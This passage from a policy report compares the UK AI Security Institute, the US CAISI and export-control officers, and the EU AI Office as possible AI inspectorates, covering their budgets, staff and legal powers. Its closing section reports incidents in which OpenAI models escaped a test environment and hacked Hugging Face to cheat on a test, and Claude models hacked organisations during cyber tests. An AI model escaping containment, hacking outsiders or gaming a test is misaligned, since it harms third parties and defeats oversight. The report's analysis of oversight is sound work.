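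Burnham told the MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". This would be close to the NRC's use of resident inspectors. In the meantime, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the institute more work: publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, helping companies with independent evaluation, and sharing its expertise with other countries. The £120 million may pay for more staff, but until they arrive the same hundred or so specialists will have to do this work.

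### Could the institute become an inspectorate?

Starting with the institute would save time. It took about two years to build up a technical staff of 90, and a new body would compete for the same candidates, including the institute's own staff. The institute's evaluators already know which engineers at a developer to ask about a model, and they have handled unreleased models and other companies' secrets. They could start learning auditing immediately. The institute is strongest in machine-learning engineering, the hardest to hire for of the skills an inspectorate needs, and it also has some security specialists.

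The institute has much less expertise in hardware. The research areas it describes include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and human influence, but none covers chips, datacenters or the verification of compute. None of the 15 senior posts filled in 2025 was obviously for a hardware or power specialist. The institute could fairly easily recruit such specialists from other industries, but they would need somewhere to practise. Its access to public supercomputers would help, although Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest of them when it opened in 2025, has only about 5,400 accelerators.

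The gap in the staff's knowledge of training runs is harder to judge. Some came from frontier developers, and the institute says that its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models, which is more than most outsiders get. But a company that cooperates voluntarily chooses what to show, and an auditor needs the logs and checkpoints that the company would rather withhold. Even an evaluator who has spent years writing tests and reads code very well may never have kept a large cluster running.

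The institute's biggest limitation is legal. *Guardrails for growth* notes that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models, reports of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Ministers once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, though the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary role (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). Asked by an MP about statutory powers in July 2025, a minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). By September 2026 the minister for AI was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

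Even a strong British law would reach only part of the industry. The committee points out that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States or China. British inspectors could visit Google DeepMind's offices in London, but they would need a company's consent, and probably the American government's, to enter its datacenter in Texas. Parliament could make the company's consent a condition of selling a model in the UK, but the company might then release the model elsewhere first.

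The main argument against giving the institute powers is that it might lose the cooperation it already has. Developers currently give it unreleased models, and it cannot fine them. If a test result could lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers would want to approve every answer, and engineers who now explain things informally might stop. This worry is plausible, and it matters most for knowledge that nobody writes down.

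Still, a legal duty would replace some of what the institute lost. Bank examiners can penalise banks, yet they read confidential reports and meet managers regularly because banks have to cooperate. The institute also did not get every model it wanted in 2024, when it relied on goodwill. For an auditor, compulsory access to models, logs and staff would probably be more useful than friendly conversation, but research on new kinds of risk would suffer more than auditing if those conversations stopped. The choice between legal powers and goodwill therefore depends on whether the government needs auditing or research more.

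It may be able to keep most of both by separating them. A small inspectorate could hold the legal powers, employ the site inspectors and sign the findings. The institute would remain a research body and provide the inspectorate with technical analysis and training, much as analysts and technicians support the IAEA's inspectors. It could also lend engineers for the parts of an audit that need them. If it lent 15 of its 100 or so technical staff, the inspectorate could put three on each of five audits at a time, and the institute would lose about 15% of its testing capacity. The separation would not fully protect the institute's relationship with companies, because they would know that an engineer who tests their models voluntarily one year might return with an inspector the next. A rule against using someone to audit a company they had recently tested on a voluntary basis would help, but it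 would further limit the small pool of engineers available.

A separate body would also have to be easier to hold to account. In September 2026 Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained that its July request to meet the institute had still not been confirmed after almost two months. Slow replies to MPs are less serious for a research institute than for an inspectorate that can enter premises and question staff. An inspectorate will face appeals from companies as well as questions from Parliament, and it will need lawyers and administrators whom the institute has had less reason to hire.

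### Institutes in other countries

Most other governments have less to build on. These are the institutes' arrangements and resources at or near their launch:

| Country | Launch | Form | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Office within a public IT agency, working with many ministries | Small central staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre |
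| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute | Plan for about 30 staff |
| Canada | November 2024 | Government institute that also funds outside researchers | C$50 million over five years |
| India | January 2025 | Network of universities and other partners | Spread among the partners |
| China | February 2025 | Association of existing laboratories, universities and state think tanks | Spread among the members |

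Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. Japan's institute has concentrated on guidance for testing and on coordinating ministries, and Singapore's on research and testing methods. South Korea's also tests models and has a basis in the country's AI law. India's and China's arrangements draw on many more researchers than they employ, but a network of universities would struggle to act as an inspectorate because its members have different employers and their own links to industry. China's association also represents the country in talks abroad. None of the six started with a right to enter a company's premises.

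Small institutes can share methods more easily than they can share staff. The UK AI Security Institute agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on evaluation practice, and the UK coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. The network focuses on testing, but it could also keep a joint list of engineers who had trained together in auditing, as the CTBTO does with the experts whom governments nominate. An institute of 30 people could not staff an audit of a frontier developer alone, but it could send two of them to join a team.

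## The US Commerce Department's AI testers and export officers

The US Department of Commerce employs people who test AI models and people who go abroad to check that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. An AI inspectorate would need both, but the two groups work separately, and neither group's job includes auditing training runs.

The Commerce Department's AI testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for American industry. The department's export officers work at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports and investigates illegal ones.

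### CAISI's names, tasks and people

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, under a 2023 executive order from President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the center its present role as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, according to NIST (2025). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

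The testing has changed less than the names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and checks the foreign models for hidden backdoors. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which would be awkward for an inspectorate that wanted to work with inspectors from other countries.

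CAISI has offices in San Francisco and Washington. NIST's December 2025 recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, lists software engineers, AI researchers, measurement specialists, and experts in cyber-security and biology, but no specialists in chip hardware, power systems or datacenters. The centre's closest work to those fields is a planned security standard for AI datacenters. NIST (2026) intended to hold a workshop with industry, look for gaps in existing standards, and then draft a baseline with stricter options. Writing the standard would teach staff a good deal about how datacenters work, but not how to find what an owner has hidden.

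It is hard to establish how many people work at CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff. If the British total is about 200, CAISI has fewer than 67. Transformer also described CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI.

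Under its agreements with frontier developers, CAISI gets access to models before and after release, and the companies waive their terms of service so that CAISI's staff can try to break the models' safeguards. CAISI reports its findings to the companies in confidence. It signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. For its size, that compares well with the 30 or so models the British institute has evaluated, although the two bodies may count differently.

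Other organisations do some of the work. The company Scale AI built *DualChem*, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, in partnership with the government, which chose the subject. Roughly 30 models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models often answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. A small centre can do more through such partnerships, as long as its own staff know enough to judge the contractor's work.

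CAISI also chairs a taskforce on AI testing whose members include the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security. The taskforce may matter more for inspection than CAISI's tests do, because these agencies have staff with security clearances, large computers and experience of secure sites, which CAISI mostly lacks.

### The order of June 2026

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall took over (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), but resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

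Between those two departures, on 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. It does not name CAISI, and NIST's director is only one of several officials whom the three agencies must consult.

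A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. Budd (2026) argued that outside researchers build on its findings and that its reports had publicised security flaws in Chinese models.

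The pause seems to have been partial. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. In November, however, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Perhaps the restriction applies mainly to American models, or officials made an exception. Either way, the public can no longer rely on CAISI to publish its findings.

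The centre still publishes guidance. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. Two of the ten practices would help an auditor a great deal, though both are voluntary. They call for developers to keep and analyse evidence of an incident and to notify the government. In November the centre issued a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model helps a person do something they could not do alone, and invited comments until 22 February 2027.

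The NSA has taken a key role in the new testing programme. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will tone down the test results, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

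There is a case for moving some of the work to the NSA, which has far more cyber-security experts and can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real attacks. But banks, foreign inspectorates and engineers at other companies can't act on classified results.

CAISI has also had little influence over decisions about particular models. Transformer reports that CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos or Fable days before the Commerce Department's export controls took them offline, but that its results seem to have mattered little in a struggle among presidential advisers. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models around then list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since it gives companies its results in confidence, but it shows that outsiders can learn little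 about a testing body that neither publishes nor gets public credit.

### What a larger centre would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated what CAISI would need to do everything the administration has asked of it. It puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund. A limited centre that could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards would cost $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one up to $84 million.

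The cost estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. Multiplying this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and other internal costs gives about $351,000 per post. Building evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million (70 posts), running the evaluations and following AI progress $13.7 million (39 posts), working with industry and foreign bodies $10.2 million (29 posts), and bringing in outside expertise $3.5 million (10 posts). These four items total $52 million and 148 posts.

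The rest pays for managers, support staff, contracts and computing. IFP adds 10% to personnel costs for other overheads, then 10% of that sum for contracts and 8% for compute:

total budget = personnel × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ 1.3 × personnel

Of the $84 million, $64.7 million would go to personnel, enough for about 184 posts at $351,000 each. Dividing the full $84 million by $351,000 would give 239 posts, which is too many because some of the money pays for contracts and computers.

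IFP's figures are slightly inconsistent. A centre of 184 people with 148 specialists has one support post for every four specialists, but IFP assumes one for every six to ten. With that ratio, the centre would have 163 to 173 people and cost $74 million to $79 million. IFP says "up to" $84 million, so it may have included a margin. A full CAISI would therefore have between 160 and 185 staff, slightly fewer than the British institute has now.

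The same formula turns the sums under discussion in Washington into approximate numbers of staff:

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Posts it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal year 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill of 2026 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal year 2027 | 59 |
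| $84 million | IFP's full centre | 184 |
| $100 million | The House bill's sponsor | 219 |

IFP assumes every post costs the same, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. The actual centre may also employ more people than the table implies if many are junior or on loan.

IFP seems optimistic in expecting most evaluations to last for many years once built, freeing engineers for other work. Models can learn the answers to widely shared tests, as Scale AI's head of policy pointed out, and the British institute's results show how fast models' cyber skills are improving. Tests that are hard today may soon be too easy to separate one model from another, and the engineers who wrote them would then have to write new ones.

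The four items in the $84 million do not cover several things important to an inspectorate: visits to datacenters, checks of serial numbers, audits of training logs, and lawyers to defend a finding when a company appeals. The compute budget, about $5.7 million, is for running tests and would cover only a small share of the cost of repeating part of a frontier developer's training run. At IFP's rates, each extra post costs $456,000 including overheads, so twenty auditors and hardware specialists would add about $9 million a year, excluding travel and equipment.

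Congress has so far discussed more funding for CAISI than it has provided. The president's request for fiscal year 2027 combined an $11 million base with $16 million for faster testing of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

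Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), he offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a July hearing that the centre could use more money and said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn much more in industry.

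In November the Associated Press still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September. Unless some of the loan is left over, the centre has a third less to spend than the $15 million that IFP called inadequate.

### How export officers check chips

BIS has legal powers, investigators, and people who visit sites, all of which CAISI lacks. Companies need a licence from the bureau to export advanced accelerators for many destinations, and it can attach conditions about who will use them and where. BIS enforces these conditions partly through end-use checks. Before a sale, officers may visit the buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. After delivery, they may return to see whether the goods arrived and are still there.

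In 2024 about a dozen export control officers did this work from American embassies and consulates. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with many new datacenters. The bureau completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, on chips but also on machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and many other goods. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal year 2025, which also covered licensing and domestic criminal investigations. Embassy trade staff and agents on short trips from the United States did some of the checks. Without them, a dozen officers doing 1,200 checks a year would each have had to complete about two a week. The number of officers may have grown since, as chip smuggling has become a bigger political issue.

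The export officers are mostly experienced special agents. New agents spend about three months at a federal academy in Georgia, where they learn to interview suspects, handle evidence and make arrests. They then study export law and learn from colleagues. This training prepares them well to notice a false invoice or an evasive manager, but it does not teach them how a computing cluster works.

BIS needs the host country's consent to carry out a check. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges the visits and sends officials along. Since October 2022, if a government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a list that restricts its purchases, and after another 60 days on a stricter list that cuts it off from most American technology. This gives governments a reason to consent. Most inspectorates have no comparable power outside their own borders. BIS can threaten the chip supply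 of a datacenter in Malaysia, for instance, while the British institute would have little influence over it.

At a datacenter, the officer has to match the machines with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald drafted a procedure for such visits that uses a random sample of serial numbers. Accelerators are awkward to count because eight of them commonly sit inside one server, and the label on the outside identifies only the server. To read the individual serial numbers, the officer has to have the case opened, which interrupts the customer's work, or get them from software that the owner controls. If each number took one minute, a sample of 300 would take five hours, which is most of a working day for an officer with another check to do that week.

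Cryptographic identification would make the officer less dependent on the owner. In 2025 proposals to the White House, IFP noted that security features in the latest NVIDIA servers could support chip tracking but were not yet robust enough to cover a whole cluster, and that the leading chips were very vulnerable to physical tampering. IFP wanted NIST to collect the existing security standards for AI hardware and fill the gaps. Either agency would benefit from a technician who could apply such standards during a visit.

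### What a visit cannot show

A good end-use check can establish how many genuine accelerators were in a building on the day of the visit, and that the company named on the licence had bought them. It is weaker evidence of where the chips were in the weeks before and after. An owner with advance notice could borrow chips for the visit, or sell them once the officer has left. Checking the same serial numbers on repeat visits makes this harder, but with 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year across all kinds of exports, few buyers can expect a second one soon.

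Chips can also be used by someone other than their owner. A datacenter in Singapore can own all its accelerators and rent them over the internet to a company in another country. The chips never move, so the serial numbers all match. To find out who used them, an officer would need customer accounts, payment records and perhaps customers' identity documents. Financial investigators already work with such records, and BIS could probably add them to its visits without hiring many new kinds of staff.

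Determining what the chips computed is much harder. An accelerator looks the same after three months of a frontier training run as it does after three months of answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, someone would have to audit the owner's records, and export officers get no practice at this in their normal work.

The end-use checks also take place abroad, which does not suit an inspectorate mainly concerned with American developers. Chips that NVIDIA sells to a datacenter in Texas are not exports, so they get no end-use check. BIS has agents in the United States, but they investigate suspected breaches of export law.

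BIS nearly took on part of the domestic job. In September 2024 it proposed requiring American companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any closely linked cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100 accelerators). The proposal relied on a law that lets the government survey the defence industry and stemmed from the same Biden order as the AI Safety Institute. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule. The rule would have given the bureau a list of large runs and clusters, which any inspectorate would want before its first visit, but the bureau would still have needed engineers to judge whether the reports were true.

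### Joining the two groups

In the Mythos affair, the Commerce Department restricted a model while its staff who knew most about models had little say. This suggests that working for the same secretary is not enough to bring the AI testers and export officers together. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, was among the officials who discussed the government's first response, according to Politico's account, as relayed by Transformer. CAISI's director joined for technical meetings the following Monday.

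A full merger could also damage CAISI's voluntary agreements, as legal powers might damage the British institute's. This is because developers would be showing unreleased models to an office whose agents carry guns and bring prosecutions. A joint team for particular inspections would be less risky. BIS agents would handle access, evidence and interviews, and a few technical staff would decide which records to request and then interpret them.

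| Task | BIS officers | CAISI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a site and securing evidence | Do this already | Would have to learn it |
| Tracing purchases and owners | Do this already | Can leave it to BIS |
| Identifying accelerators | Check labels and papers; would need technical tests | Know how to use them; would need hardware training |
| Reading code and training logs | Would need enough to spot missing records | Read code well; would need practice on large runs |
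| Testing the finished model | Can leave it to CAISI | Do this already |
| Tracing power and cooling | Would need an engineer | Would need an engineer |

BIS agents could probably learn their part faster. An experienced agent already knows how to run a visit, and would need a course, perhaps a month long like UNMOVIC's, on accelerators, logs and how to calculate training compute. Evaluators could pick up the basics of inspection by accompanying agents on real end-use checks. It would take them longer to learn about very large training runs, and Commerce has no frontier training cluster for them to practise on. The Department of Energy's supercomputers would be the best substitute, and the taskforce that CAISI chairs already includes that department.

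If CAISI has the 33 posts that its 2026 budget implied, lending six people for inspections would take away almost a fifth of its staff. It would make more sense to hire six more people who have worked on large clusters, which would cost about $2.7 million a year at IFP's rates. The department would also need to hire power engineers, since neither its AI testers nor its export officers include any.

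It is less clear whether Commerce is the right home. Its main purpose is to help American business grow, which could conflict with an inspector's duty to report that a leading company has broken the rules. Obernolte's bill would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have talked about moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has the computers and a long history of guarding secrets, but a move there would separate the evaluators from the export officers.

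Legal protection probably matters more than the choice of department. CAISI lost a director after four days, and officials reportedly issued an instruction that ended its freedom to publish its test results. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to abolish, but a future inspectorate would also need rules on who can dismiss its head and who may see a finding before it is final. An engineer has little reason to leave a well-paid job at a developer for an office that might lose its work within months.

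## The European Commission's AI Office

CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for this work, and was still recruiting staff for it when it received the powers. The UK, by contrast, hired about a hundred technical staff for an institute with no legal powers.

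The Office opened in 2024 within the Commission's department for digital policy. It has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and most promote AI in fields such as robotics and health. Two units enforce the AI Act. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the AI Safety unit, examines the most advanced models for risks such as cyber-attacks and loss of control.

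### Powers over models

The main powers are in Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act. They cover general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), such as the models behind chatbots.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. A developer that sends false or incomplete information risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the developer trained it. An auditor who wanted training logs would probably start with an Article 91 request.

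Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with the rules, restrict sales of a model or withdraw it. If an evaluation has raised serious concern, the Commission can also order the developer to reduce the risk.

The Commission set out the access it may request in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), less than two weeks before the powers took effect. This includes source code, the model's parameters and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

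The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are conversations with the developer's staff, and to use its formal powers if these fail.

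### Training sites and datacenters

None of the three articles gives officials a right to enter a building. The Commission can ask for access to the computers that run a model, but only for an evaluation. In practice, officials would probably log in to the computers rather than count them.

The Office gained a right of entry in August 2026, though under a different part of the Act. The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new provision, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu), lets officials enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. In some countries the Office will need a court's permission first.

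This right covers only premises "located in the Union", and it concerns only AI systems, which are finished products, not the models inside them. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office supervises most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT seems to qualify, so officials investigating a suspected breach involving it could enter OpenAI's European offices, where they might also find records about the model. Article 75a allows the use of such information for the purposes of the whole Act, so the Office could perhaps use these records in a case about the model, but a company might well challenge this in court.

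The Office can't send inspectors to a training cluster in Texas under either set of rules. It can demand the cluster's logs, electricity bills and purchase records under Article 91, but it can't check on site that the machines match those records. A developer that feared losing the European market might agree to a visit, but the Act doesn't require it to.

### How many people enforce the rules

Published staff numbers for the Office look inconsistent until one separates the whole Office from the two units that enforce the Act.

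| Date | Staff | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole Office |
| 2026, before August | Over 40 | AI Safety unit |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models |
| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | Both enforcing units |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | Posts expected in both enforcing units |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave the figures of 140 and 40 in reply to a question from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lower figure of 36, apparently for the same unit. Some people may have left between the two counts, or one count may include support or temporary staff that the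 other leaves out.

The last two figures are from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission fills all the new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Federal regulators had about as many examiners inside JPMorgan Chase alone in 2012. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described an expansion of 38 people on 31 July as if they were about to start work. These are probably the same posts, since the numbers are so close. If so, many of the new staff will not arrive until 2027.

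Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 staff. They had about a third of that when the powers took effect, and would have a little over half with the new posts. The Office's duties have also grown since he gave that figure, because the July amendment made it the sole supervisor of many AI products. The amendment lets the Office recover its full enforcement costs, including staff, from companies that break the rules on those products. But the Office must prove a breach first, so it cannot use this money to fund investigators in advance.

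### Why hiring was slow

In about September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the office's recruitment problems. Commission staff must be EU citizens, which rules out most engineers at American and British developers. Pressure to keep a balance among the 27 nationalities narrows the choice further, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this was probably a political preference rather than a written rule. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface said that few AI experts have European nationality, and that many of those had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

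Applicants waited several months, and some took other jobs in the meantime, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. The pay, though good by European standards, was far below what AI companies offer. At least two members of the Office left in 2025 for the British institute, which has looser hiring rules. The Office also started with €46.5 million, less than half what the institute had.

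Senior posts stayed empty for even longer. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who guides the evaluation of models, closed in December 2024. In September 2025 that post was still vacant, and the AI Safety unit had no head. By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, had become chief scientific adviser, which seems to be the same job. If so, the Commission took up to 20 months after applications closed to fill it, and for much of that time the unit had to recruit specialists without a scientific lead or a head.

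The Office has still hired some strong people, but not as many as it planned. It recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024. The AI Safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and others came from Google and the British institute. In September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure for 2026 was "more than 140", which suggests that fewer than half of these recruits had arrived, or that others had left.

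The 40 or so new posts are contract positions, which may be easier to fill than permanent ones. But if the contracts are short, the Office will have the same difficulty as the British institute, whose recent senior appointments last only two years.

### The scientific panel and contractors

The Commission can also use outside experts. In June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel of 60 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. Their listed fields include testing what models can do, cyber-security and measuring compute, but not datacenters or chip hardware.

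The panel avoids part of the nationality problem because its members need not be EU citizens. No more than three can come from any one country, and 13 of the 60 are from outside the EU, including from the United States, Canada and China. Abate is listed as a member and is also the Commission's chief scientific adviser, which is another sign of how small the pool of experts is.

Panel members can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, or ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. They also advise on which models count as posing systemic risk. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

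The panel cannot do much of the routine work, because its members have other jobs. If each gave the Office 20 days a year, that would total 1,200 days, the work of between five and six full-time employees.

For longer assignments, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose panel members directly, draw up a standing list after an open call, or hire contractors through its usual procurement procedure. The rules restrict the appointment of some people, notably those with recent ties to a developer. For inspections of AI products, the Office can borrow investigators from national authorities or ask those authorities to visit a site for it. Like American export officers, these investigators would need an engineer to tell them which records matter.

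The Commission has cited much of this in response to critics who say it has too few people. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a reply that most of the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber-security, and that ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, was helping. She added that developers would have to answer requests for information from August, and to give access to their models where necessary.

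Legal powers save the Office some work, because the developer has to collect the evidence and can't ignore awkward questions. But the Office still has to read what arrives. In August the Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The enforcing units have 71 people, including lawyers and administrators, which is roughly two per company. The whole Office has 140 staff, but about half of them work on something else.

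### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

Two incidents made public in the last weeks before the Office's powers took effect were the first serious test of those powers. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. About a week later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cyber-security tests. Officials said both companies had informed the Commission before the public knew, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

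Both companies also gave the Office documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office decided these were not enough and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not publicly name the companies, but said requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

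The Act may not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. MLex (2026) reports that some lawmakers and lawyers think the law may need changing to cover such risks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg an argument for applying the Act. They said that developers of the most powerful models have a duty to assess and reduce the models' risks, and that letting a model escape during internal research may breach that duty.

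OpenAI's case for using the exemption for unreleased models may depend largely on which models were involved. The case would be weaker if Sol was already on sale when the test took place, and stronger if the model existed only inside the company. If the courts accept that internal models are exempt, the Office will have little power over the period when a model is newest and its developer knows least about it. Inspectors would most want to examine training and internal testing, so this dispute may matter more to them than the fines.

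On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

### What the investigations require of the staff

The Office's engineers would first need to reconstruct what the models did. A developer's logs should show each command a model gave and each internet connection it made. Hugging Face and the other victims will have their own records of the break-ins. If these records differ from the logs, the engineers would need to find out why, as an auditor would if two estimates of a training run's compute differed. They would also need to establish whether the models reached any organisation in the EU, which is one of the Commission's questions.

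The investigators would find it harder to decide whether the test environment was good enough. OpenAI could not have repaired a flaw that nobody knew about, but it might have built the environment so that a single flaw would not let a model out. A security engineer who has designed such environments can judge what was reasonable, but someone working from a checklist probably can't. The investigators would also need to question the people who ran the test about what the company had learned beforehand about the model's hacking skills, and how quickly its staff noticed the escape.

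The Office may then want to test the models itself, for which it would need its own secure environment. The British institute's accident in July shows that a public body can also fail to contain a model. Because the Commission can make a developer turn off its logging, the Office might have the only record of such a test.

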